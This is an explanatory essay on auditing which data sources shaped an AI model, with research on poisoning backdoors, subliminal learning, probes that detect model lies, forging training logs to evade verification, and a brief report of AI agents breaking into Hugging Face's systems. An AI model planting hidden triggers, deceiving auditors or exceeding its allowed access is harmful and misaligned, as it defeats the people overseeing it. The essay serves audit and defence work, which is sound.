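Leave-one-out gives zero to every redundant source, which seems wrong if the question is which sources helped cause a result. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern consider an election won 11–0. No single vote changed the outcome, yet the votes plainly caused the victory. They count something as a cause if some set of other changes would make it decisive. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes needed. If five of the eleven voters had switched, the result would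 have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been decisive, so *N* is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In an actual 6–5 result, *N* is 0 and each winning vote has responsibility 1.

Suppose the event to be explained is that a model trained on sources A and B reaches 80% accuracy. In the redundant case, each source becomes decisive only once the other is removed, so each has responsibility 1/2. In the synergistic case, each has responsibility 1. Responsibility therefore distinguishes the two cases, which Shapley values do not, and it still gives redundant sources a value above zero. But it cannot be used to divide money, because the values need not add up to 1. In a 6–5 election, for example, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1.

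Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility also separates a cause from an unused backup. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first. Her responsibility is 1/2, because her throw would be decisive only if Billy's were cancelled. Billy's responsibility is 0. Similarly, if a lender's software deletes duplicates and Bank A's copy of a record arrives before Bank B's, only A's copy reaches the model. Retraining can't reveal this, because accuracy would be the same with A, with B or with both. The auditor would have to find it in the pipeline's logs.

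One-at-a-time tests can miss a lot when there are many backups. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that in recommender systems such tests recovered under 8% of the cases in which a component was responsible in this sense. But a high score doesn't establish fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of the definition, and give the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect he didn't know about. Similarly, a bank that unknowingly supplied false records could have a responsibility of 1 for a bad decision and still not deserve blame.

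### Credit by volume

These measures all require retraining with different combinations of sources. Giving a supplier of 1% of the data 1% of the credit avoids the retraining but can be very inaccurate. In data poisoning, for example, someone plants documents to change a model's behaviour, and the effect can be far out of proportion to the number of documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the training data and tested whether the models had picked up a hidden fault, producing gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.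 The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, so a developer who divided a million dollars among suppliers by volume of text would pay $1.60 for them.

The result also combines redundancy and synergy. Suppose that ten people had each supplied 50 of the 500 documents, and that the fault appears only if there are at least 250. One person's documents alone would not cause the fault, and removing them would not prevent it, since 450 would remain. Each person's leave-one-out figure is therefore zero, even though the ten together caused the fault. Five others would have to drop out before any one person became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6, like the voters in the 11–0 election.

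Volume sometimes matters. Souly and colleagues studied narrow, hidden behaviours and found that further training on clean data weakened one of them. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) instead measured general quality by how well a model predicted clean text. The loss of quality followed a power law in the *share* of corrupted data, roughly *C* × share^*a*, where *C* and *a* varied with the model's size and how long it had trained.

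*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how planted text changes a model's preference for one named entity over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when planted text made up 0.001% of the training data and by 18.6 points when it made up 0.1%, so a hundred times as much text had about six times the effect. Later fine-tuning removed much of this effect, and over 85% of it in larger models. The same supplier's influence can therefore depend on how many documents it contributed, on their share of the training data or on what the developer did afterwards, according to which behaviour the auditor measures.

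### Credit by content

Another shortcut is to read the data and credit the sources whose content resembles the behaviour, but this can fail because of subliminal learning. If a model likes owls, for example, the cause may not be documents about owls. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student came to prefer that animal too.

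van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the result and extended it to politicians. A student of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers. A control student, trained on data from a teacher with no such instruction, named him in 0.06%. They also trained a classifier to tell one animal-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored an AUC of 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

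*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to reproduce those numbers shifts its activations in nearly the same direction, which also represents loving owls in the student. Undoing the shift removed more than half of the effect. A different model represents owls and numbers differently, so the same data does not pass on the preference. In this sense the data and the student's starting weights are synergistic, so an auditor can't find the data's contribution by examining the data alone.

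The effect has limits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of three models, and students chose some animals less often after training on output from teachers that favored them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a popular low-cost method that trains a small addition to the weights, and disappears when developers train all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. These findings make the effect less likely to be widespread, though they don't rule it out for the many developers who use LoRA.

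When subliminal learning does occur, what the student picks up can differ from what the teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students' related preferences often rise by more than the preference the teacher had. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that students of a cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. After the student was trained on the numbers, an image generator that used it to read prompts also drew more cats.

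Filtering by keyword fails for a similar reason. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on a teacher's predicted word probabilities but excluded the name of a company the teacher favoured. The students' average probability for the name still rose to 0.40, because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of related words. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, add that even an auditor who traced the behaviour to the right data would not see how the data caused it.

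Credit is hardest to divide when an effect comes from how examples were selected. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Training on a specially selected subset made models more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) than training on a random subset, and this worked across different models. The original contributors supplied every example in the subset, but the increase in sycophancy came from whoever chose which examples to keep.

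## Choosing the audit question and the access it needs

Different measures can give the same source different amounts of credit, so an auditor should choose her measure before she has results. Otherwise, someone can pick whichever figure suits them. She first decides what happened, what counts as one source, which of the four questions is in dispute, and what evidence would settle it.

### Writing the question down

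Suppose Bank C complains that the lender "is still using our data". This could mean the model that refused Ana, a newer version, or an old file that nobody opens. An auditor can check a narrower claim, such as that the model that refused Ana on 3 March was trained on Bank C's records, although the contract had lapsed in January. The date and version matter because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an unchanged model can behave differently after a change to its filters or to the databases it searches, so a finding about a test copy may not hold for the system that customers use.

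The auditor also has to decide whether the source is Bank C or each of its 50,000 borrowers. Removing one borrower's record would probably change nothing, while removing all 50,000 could change many decisions about the self-employed. If Bank A legitimately supplied the same repayment history for some of Bank C's borrowers, the auditor should also say beforehand whether those rows count as Bank C's data.

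Bank C's complaint is about use and permission, so the auditor doesn't need to pay to measure how much its data affected the result. Ana wants to know whether she would have got the loan without her phone records, which requires a different audit and different evidence.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose that auditors decide what would settle a question by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes one claim is true until the evidence against it is strong enough. She chooses the presumption, the decision rule and the tolerated error rate in advance. She also states her assumptions about how the system produced the evidence, because she can't calculate an error rate without them.

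The presumption affects how the parties behave. If the auditor presumes that the lender complied, Bank C has to prove otherwise, and the lender does best by handing over as little as possible. Reversing the presumption gives the lender a reason to open its records. Cen and Alur cite New York City's law on automated hiring tools, whose rules call for statistically significant bias audits but don't specify the presumption. They point out that a test can reject a presumption with statistical significance but can't confirm it. So if the auditor presumes that the lender left Bank C's data out and her test finds no evidence against this, she has not shown that the lender left it out.

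An auditor should also account for how the number of tests affects the error rate. If she tests all four banks' data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the tests are independent, she has about a 19% chance of making at least one false accusation. If she plans to test only Bank C, she should say so before she starts.

### The least evidence that can answer each question

The evidence depends on whether the system read the data when it made the decision or learned from it during training.

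| Question | Data read for one decision (Ana's phone records) | Training data (Bank C's borrowers) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system use it? | Logs of what the model received | The training data, with logs that tie it to this model; output probabilities give statistical evidence at best |
| How much did it count? | Output probabilities, with the records changed or left out | Weights and training data for an estimate; the ability to retrain for a direct measurement |
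| What would have happened without it? | Outputs only, if the auditor can resubmit the application without the records | The ability to retrain |
| Did the owner have permission? | Logs, and Ana's consent form | Training data and logs, and the contract |

Outputs can sometimes prove that a system used certain data, but they are poor evidence that it didn't. If Ana's score changes when the auditor changes only her phone records, the model uses them. If the score stays the same, the model may ignore them, or her bank transactions may carry the same information.

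A model's outputs may reveal little about its training data, as litigation over news articles illustrates. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary from a site that follows copyright cases, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. In the same filing, OpenAI defends pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) on articles as transformative, an argument that assumes such training took place. An auditor with only a few thousand chats would most likely have found no copying and learned almost nothing about whether the articles were in the training data.

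Auditors can't rely on a language model's explanations of its own decisions, because these tend not to match how the model reached them (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*). Methods that explain a decision only by changing the inputs and watching the outputs can also fail to find which inputs caused it.

Cen and Alur nevertheless consider black-box access, the ability to query a system and see its answers, the minimum for any audit. They argue that training data alone can't establish how a system behaves, because the same data can produce many different models. That is right for questions about behaviour. But an auditor asking about past events, such as whether the lender trained on Bank C's records, will usually learn more from the training data and logs than from any number of queries. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries cannot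 reveal a developer's intentions or practices.

### How far can more queries make up for less access?

An auditor can ask for more queries and computing power as well as more access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three together in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* For each of three audit tasks, they trained a second neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities, and then the activations of the hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. They used the probe's size to represent computing power and ran every combination 64 times.

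The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, but seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's average outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs.

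The second task used 1,500 small classifiers and a dishonest developer. When asked about one input, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a similar input that got the opposite prediction. This is like a lender being asked to score Ana's file and returning the result for a similar applicant whom the model accepts. A probe given only the predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries or weights it had. On average, adding the raw score raised the probe's AUC by 0.08, adding the layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

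This weakens one of Cen and Alur's arguments for black-box audits, that the results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the developer passes on the system's real answers. Cen and Alur do list manipulation as an unsolved problem.

In the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, the average AUC was 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to one layer therefore improved detection slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did. For one of the four models, Mistral, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. One resource can sometimes replace another, but how much of it is needed depends on the task and the model.

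The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they were not trained on, with an average AUC of 0.67 instead of 0.99, and more access made them worse on some kinds. An audit method tested on one kind of data may likewise do worse on another.

None of the three tasks concerns data sources, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights and training data to later work. Their result probably applies to Ana's question, because the effect of her phone records on the score shows up in the outputs, as the fairness gap did. It applies poorly to Bank C's question. No number of queries to the existing model will produce the model that the lender would have had without Bank C, so the auditor still needs the data. In one experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. The experiment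 doesn't separate the value of the data from that of the weights.

### Assurance levels

An auditor's report should make clear how much she took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this, AAL-1 to AAL-4, with more access and less trust at each level. They propose the levels for safety claims, but if a publisher asked whether a developer had trained on its archive, the levels would support roughly these findings.

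| Level | Access relevant to training data | What the auditor could report |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | The company's attestations about its training | "The company states that it did not use the archive, and we saw nothing that contradicts this" |
| AAL-2, months | Subsets of the data and samples of training logs | "We did not find the archive in the parts we examined" |
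| AAL-3, several years | The training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic proof of their origin | "We searched the data for all known major training runs and did not find the archive" |
| AAL-4, continuous | The same, with logs that reveal tampering and checks on the hardware | "We did not find the archive, and we would probably have detected an attempt to hide it" |

At AAL-2, how much an auditor can learn from the subset depends heavily on who picks it. In Souly and colleagues' models, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden fault. If the auditor draws 1% of the documents at random, she has about an 8% chance of missing every document from a source with 250, and about a 60% chance for a source with 50. If the company picks the subset, she can't calculate these chances. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors at this level assume that the samples are representative and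 that nobody is actively deceiving them.

They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. These figures are for companies with huge models and many secret projects. The invented lender has one table of 200,000 borrowers. An auditor could read it all in an afternoon, but she would still have to check that the lender trained on that table.

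### The dispute over access

Companies have real reasons to limit what auditors see. According to Cen and Alur, the training procedure is arguably a commercial model's most valuable intellectual property. Goyal and colleagues note that even query access lets outsiders copy some of a model's abilities or extract training data from it. The people whose records are in the data also have an interest in limiting access. Bank C's borrowers may never have agreed to the lender's use of their records, and an audit that gives those records to another stranger further reduces their privacy.

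The dispute over evaluators who work inside AI companies became public in the autumn of 2026. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that evaluators should be free to publish their findings. But according to people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both have sought significant control over publication. They fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would have company staff watch evaluators work, and another would bar them from working at two laboratories at once. Evaluators can need information that a company regards as secret in order to judge a risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

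Goyal and colleagues describe how limited outside investigators' access can be, even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public.

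Casper and colleagues describe ways to limit the risk of leaks, some with precedents in other fields. Auditors could run their tests through a remote interface that doesn't release the weights. They could also develop the tests on mock versions of the model and data, and the company would then run them on the real ones. Or they could work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors already see confidential records under non-disclosure terms and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

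These replies are stronger for on-site work than for remote tools. Casper and colleagues call designing a secure and flexible interface an open problem, and Brundage and colleagues report that one system for mutually protected evaluations has been tried only on small models that were not in production. Brundage and colleagues also want secure environments to stop the company from observing or influencing the tests, which is hard to reconcile with having the company's staff watch.

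Questions about sources may be easier to settle than this dispute suggests, because the auditor seldom needs to take data off the developer's machines. A publisher can supply a list of its articles, and the auditor can search for them there and leave with only a count of the matches. She can also count Bank C's rows without reading anyone's name. But she needs to choose the search herself and check that she is searching the right data.

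### Requests for the first day

Some evidence disappears quickly, and some requests take weeks to meet. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that news publishers suing OpenAI allege that the company spent two years misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets and logs for their content. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accuse it of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. Whether or not these allegations are true, an auditor can guard against both problems by asking early. Her list of requests might look like this.

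- Suspend all deletion of datasets, logs, contracts and saved versions of the model, including automatic deletion.
- Identify the exact version that made the disputed decision, with its settings, and give the auditor a way to confirm that it is the version customers used.
- List every source of training data and run-time data, with delivery dates, and every tool that staff already have for searching them.
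- Provide the training code, settings, starting weights and order of the data, with an estimate of what one retraining run would cost.
- Provide the contracts and consent forms for the disputed source, and any earlier complaints or audits that mention it.
- Name the people who built the data pipeline, and let the auditor interview them without their managers.
- Have a senior manager sign a statement on whether the company used the source, so that someone is responsible if it turns out to be false.
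- Agree in writing who may redact the report, on what grounds, and who decides if the two sides disagree.
- Put any refusal in writing, with a reason. Where a company gives no adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already allow.

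## Tracing data to the model and checking the records

A company may be unable to list its data sources when an auditor asks for them. In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote an internal memo warning that they had too little control over how their systems used data. They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" The news site Motherboard published parts of the leaked memo in 2022.

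Facebook mixed user data that came under different rules, including data from other companies and sensitive categories. Regulators expected the company to promise not to use a given kind of data for a given purpose, but its engineers wrote that they could not confidently make that promise. Facebook had already broken such a limit once. It had taken phone numbers that users provided to secure their accounts and used them for advertising and friend suggestions, until Gizmodo and academic researchers exposed the practice.

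Facebook replied that the memo left out its "extensive processes and controls" and so could not show that the company was breaking privacy law. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties thought the memo was an admission that it was. Facebook's representatives also told Motherboard that the company did not yet have technical control over every piece of data, although it had some tools, such as a flag that stays with a user's data after the user opts out of advertising. An auditor should probably give that statement more weight than the metaphor, because the company made it openly while defending itself.

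### Following one field through Meta's systems

Facebook, now called Meta, has since built tools to trace its data. An engineering post by the company follows one example, the religion that a user enters in Facebook Dating. Meta uses this to suggest matches and has promised not to use it to personalise its other products.

Meta first made an inventory of its tables, web endpoints and AI models, described the fields in each, and labelled what the fields contained, since a column called "identity" might hold people's religions. This took several years because there were millions of items.

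Meta begins tracing data with static code analysis, in which software examines a program's code without running it to determine where a value could go. This analysis can report paths that the program never takes, so Meta also samples real requests as they run and compares the incoming values with those sent to logs and databases.

| Value coming in | Value written to a log | Result | Confidence that data flowed |
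|---|---|---|---|
| "Atheist" | "Atheist" | Exact match | High |
| "Buddhist" | A longer record that includes "religion: Buddhist" | Contained | High |
| A list of two religions, "Catholic" and "Christian" | "count: 2" | No match | Low |

The count in the last row came from the list but contains none of the list's text. Meta keeps such pairs in a larger and noisier set and sends them to human reviewers. Matching could also produce a false match, for instance if a log contained the word "Christian" because it was somebody's first name.

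Cases like the last row are common in pipelines that prepare training data. The invented lender would turn Bank C's list of payment dates into a count of late payments, say 3, and comparing the text would not connect the 3 with the dates.

Once the religion data is in Meta's data warehouse, most processing is done with database queries. Meta logs the queries, and an analyser identifies which columns feed which, for example that "religion" in one table becomes "target_religion" in another. For AI models, software reads the configuration file of each training job. The file in Meta's example names a table of training data, an input variable called a religion score, and the model that ranks possible matches. Joining the links from the query logs and configuration files gives a graph that runs from the profile form to the model.

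The whole graph is too big to read, so developers start at the religion field and follow the links outward. At each uncertain link, they decide whether religion data passed through. Rejecting a link also removes everything beyond it, which saves a lot of work, but one wrong rejection could hide every later use of the data.

The graph can show that religion data reached the ranking model, but not how the model used it. The graph would look the same whether training gave the religion score a large weight or one close to zero. A missing path is even weaker evidence, because the tools only sample requests and depend on people to recognise transformed values. Meta's post gives no figure for how many flows the tools miss.

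The graph also covers only Meta's own systems. Singh, Cobbe and Norval's idea of decision provenance is broader. It means recording the whole chain that leads to a decision, and what follows from it, across organisations. For Ana, the record would run from the phone company and the four banks to the version of the model that scored her, then to the refusal and to anyone the lender told about it.

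### Labels that travel with the data

Meta built Policy Zones to prevent misuse of data, which a lineage graph cannot do. The system attaches labels to data and checks them whenever a program moves the data. Meta's introduction to the system explains it with an invented rule that banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not into banana bread. Engineers label the banana database. When a web request reads from it, the system flags each place that the request writes to. The engineers add the label to one log, whose use is allowed, and stop the request from writing banana data to another. After dealing with every flag, they switch the system from logging mode to enforcement mode, which blocks any new flow that breaks the rule. An auditor should ask for the date of that switch, because a forbidden flow before it may have produced only a warning.

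Derived data must carry restrictions at least as strict as those on the data it came from. A system in Meta's data warehouse checks tens of millions of data flows a day against this principle. Applying the principle without exceptions leads to "label creep", in which labels spread until nearly everything carries one.

Suppose the lender labels each bank's records and then calculates the average default rate in every postcode. The table of averages depends on all four banks, so it gets four labels. Every table that uses the averages, and every report built from those tables, inherits all four. When Bank C's contract lapses, a strict system would block almost everything the lender does, including work in which Bank C's borrowers made up a tiny part of one average.

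Meta's answer is reclassification, which lets engineers stop a label from spreading when the transformed data is no longer sensitive. They need a reason that the label's rules allow, such as a review by human experts or a mathematical technique that protects individuals' privacy. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists label creep and managing reclassification among the challenges of designing the system. An auditor should ask for the list of reclassifications early, since each one marks a place where tracking stopped on someone's judgment.

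An AI model also inherits the labels of the data read by its training job. The lender's model would therefore carry all four banks' labels, like the table of averages. That would be correct, but a label is either present or absent, so it can't show that Bank C's data matters a great deal for self-employed applicants and not at all for Ana. Tracking also doesn't work for some programs. Meta calls steps written in general-purpose code "opaque operators", and where it can't yet track data through them, it keeps the data in separate stores.

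### Different data, the same weights

So far the auditor has relied on the company's own records, and she still has to check whether they match the model she is auditing. For example, a lender that had trained on Bank C's borrowers could later delete those rows and hand over the shorter table as the original.

She could check by recomputing steps from a proof of learning, the training log described earlier, and comparing her results with the saved weights. She has to allow for small differences because computers round numbers differently.

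A dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance by forging, a method Thudi and colleagues introduced for replacing minibatches in the training log. To hide one training example, the developer goes through each step that used it, draws many random minibatches from the rest of the data, and computes how each would have changed the weights. He then logs the minibatch whose update is closest to the actual one. This removes the example from the log without changing the model's weights.

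This works because averages of many examples resemble each other. Let σ² measure how much the gradients of single examples vary, and let *b* be the number of examples in a minibatch. The chance that a minibatch's average gradient is further than ε from the overall average is at most σ²/(*b*ε²). If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, this bound is 10% for minibatches of 1,000 and 1% for minibatches of 10,000. Two minibatches whose average gradients are both within 0.1 of the overall average are within 0.2 of each other, so larger minibatches are easier to swap.

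Thudi and colleagues tested the method on LeNet5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With minibatches of 1,000, the forged steps produced weights that differed from the saved ones by only about 10⁻⁶. When the forger could choose from just 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the data, the error was still below 10⁻⁴.

They concluded that neither the final weights nor the whole series of saved weights can prove that a developer left an example out. The lender's weights therefore can't prove that it never used a particular borrower's file. An auditor has to check the process that produced the weights instead, and that process must be designed so that outsiders can check it.

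### How close a forgery has to be

Later researchers accepted that different data can give nearly the same weights, but questioned whether the match is close enough to fool a verifier. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* measured how far honest recomputations differ from the original. For a LeNet model, the difference was around 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ on another type. At the two more precise number formats tested, forgeries that replaced a whole minibatch produced errors at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest error. At bfloat16, a less precise format, their errors were still about 100 times as large. A verifier who knows how large honest errors are would catch these forgeries.

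Replacing one example in a large minibatch is easier because all the other examples stay the same. The error ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times that of an honest recomputation, depending on the example and the stage of training. At bfloat16, with one example in 100 replaced, some forgeries had errors as small as those of honest recomputations. The easiest examples to hide were those the model already predicted well, since they barely changed the weights.

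So the lender would find it much easier to hide one borrower's data than a whole bank's. Bank C supplied a quarter of the training data, and a random minibatch of 1,000 borrowers would contain about 250 of its borrowers. To hide the bank's data, the lender would have to replace all of them at essentially every step without leaving an error that stands out.

The auditor must decide how much error to allow. If she tests on her own processor and sets the limit at 10⁻⁸, she may reject an honest developer who trained on a different type, but a limit of 10⁻⁶ leaves more room for forgeries. Baluta and others, whose work the same paper discusses, would allow no error, provided the verifier has the original software, hardware and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Existing forgeries never reach zero error, but an honest recomputation can if the developer turned off a feature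 that lets the processor choose the fastest order of operations.

It is less clear that nobody could forge a step exactly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* finds that infinitely many minibatches may give the same gradient if the data can take any values. Finding one made of valid data, such as images with permitted pixel values, may be computationally infeasible, but that is a conjecture. The bounds from Dixit and colleagues, described earlier, limit how often close matches occur, but a forger could still search hard for one. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes a proof system meant to resist forged records, points out that the forger can also use a substitute minibatch of a different size from the original.

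Recomputation can't detect a swap between identical rows, even with a limit of zero. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a castle from borrowed Lego bricks, where two friends have lent identical bricks and one wants hers back. If Banks A and C both supplied the same row for a borrower, the lender can claim to have used Bank A's copy when it used Bank C's, and every recomputation will still match. As with the duplicate records discussed earlier, the auditor needs logs or delivery records to establish whose copy the lender used.

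### Signed bills and audit trails

One remedy is to have someone other than the developer write the record while the training runs. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does this. A developer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings. The platform runs the training and issues a signed bill of materials, which lists everything that went into the training and everything that came out.

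For each file, the bill contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. Anyone who later receives the training table can recalculate its hash and compare it with the one in the bill. If the lender had used this platform, it could not have deleted Bank C's rows afterwards and passed off the shorter table as the original.

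The bill took about 0.4 seconds to produce, whether training had lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The main drawback for the developer is that the platform runs only approved TensorFlow programs for classification and regression. If it accepted arbitrary code, that code could falsify the bill.

Everyone also has to trust the platform and its signing key. The prototype covers only the training step, so if the lender merged the four banks' records into one file before uploading it, the bill would list that file but not the banks. The platform checks that a dataset has a valid structure, but Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned or biased data in the right format will pass this check.

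*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail, a dated record that reveals later tampering and links technical events to the decisions behind them. For training data, the trail would include each part's source, collection method and licence, the filters applied, and the version used in training. It would also name the people who approved the data or waived a rule for it.

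In an invented example of why audit trails are needed, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators want to know which version gave the advice, with what settings, and who approved it. In many companies, that information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. A good audit trail would put it in one place, but it protects entries from tampering only after someone makes them. If an employee records that Bank C's contract is valid when it has lapsed, the trail will preserve the mistake.

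### A training run that anyone can replay

Some checks on training are only statistical. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, include proof of learning and the related proof-of-training-data in this group. They argue that such checks could miss a hidden fault planted with a few documents, and 250 were enough in the poisoning experiments described earlier. As an alternative, they present a language model whose every training step other people can reproduce bit for bit.

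Publishing the data and code is not enough to let others reproduce a model exactly, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the second 0.4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different processor models split them differently.

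Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of addition in every sum, along with other details that vary between machines, such as the treatment of numbers very close to zero. They also fixed the order of the documents, so that it doesn't depend on how many processors are running. An ordinary computer can then replay one step of the cluster's work and compare a hash of the result with the published one. The check needs no tolerance for small numerical differences, which a forger could otherwise exploit.

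OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Training took 29.5 days on 48 H100 processors. The reproducible software was about five times slower than an optimised version in PyTorch, a standard toolkit, and hashing added about six seconds to each step. Because of this overhead and limited resources, the team used a tenth as much text as was used for the comparable model OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo.

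The fixed document order is especially useful for questions about sources. The data came from four public collections, and a published random seed determines which collection supplies the next document and which document it is, so an investigator can work out exactly which documents the model saw and when. The run used about 89% of each collection and no document twice, so she can also show that the run never reached a particular document. But two of the collections were drawn from the web, and the team did not remove near-duplicates shared between them, so a page the run never reached in one may have entered through the other.

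Replaying the whole run on one ordinary machine is infeasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Together, the volunteers would have to check nearly all 80,957 steps to reliably catch tampering with a single one. Checking 1,000 steps at random would have about a 1.2% chance of finding a single altered step, or about a 46% chance of finding at least one if 50 had been altered.

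The lender's model is small enough for an auditor to repeat the entire training, and she can do so exactly if the lender used settings that allow it. If her final weights differ from the lender's, she can find the first step where the two runs differ without comparing every step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for settling disputes over long computations. The two sides compare their results at the halfway point, then search the first half in the same way if they disagree there, or the second half if they agree. Even for a run as long as OPEN-1B's, this would take 17 comparisons.

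### Proofs that keep the data secret

Anyone can check OPEN-1B because all its data is public, but the lender can't publish 200,000 people's loan records. It could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

The lender would start by publishing a commitment, a code that fixes the dataset without disclosing it. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies this idea to XGBoost, the tree-based method mentioned earlier. A lender that ran the stated training procedure on the committed data can always produce a valid proof that its model came from doing so, and a dishonest lender can't produce one unless it has a dataset that really gives that model. The person checking the proof learns nothing else about the dataset or the model.

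The proof would show Bank C that the model came from the committed data, but because that data stays secret, Bank C would not know whether its own borrowers were included. To show that they were not, the lender would have to prove separately that no committed row matches any row on Bank C's list. Bank C would also need to know that the committed model is the one that scores customers.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing proofs by what they certify, and each kind leaves a different question about sources open.

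| Proof | What it certifies | What an auditor still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Of a model's use | A committed model gave this output for this input | What data trained the model |
| Of training or fine-tuning | Every update followed from the committed data and weights | Where the committed data came from |
| Of one property | A single stated fact, such as that the developer added the promised privacy noise | Everything else about the training |

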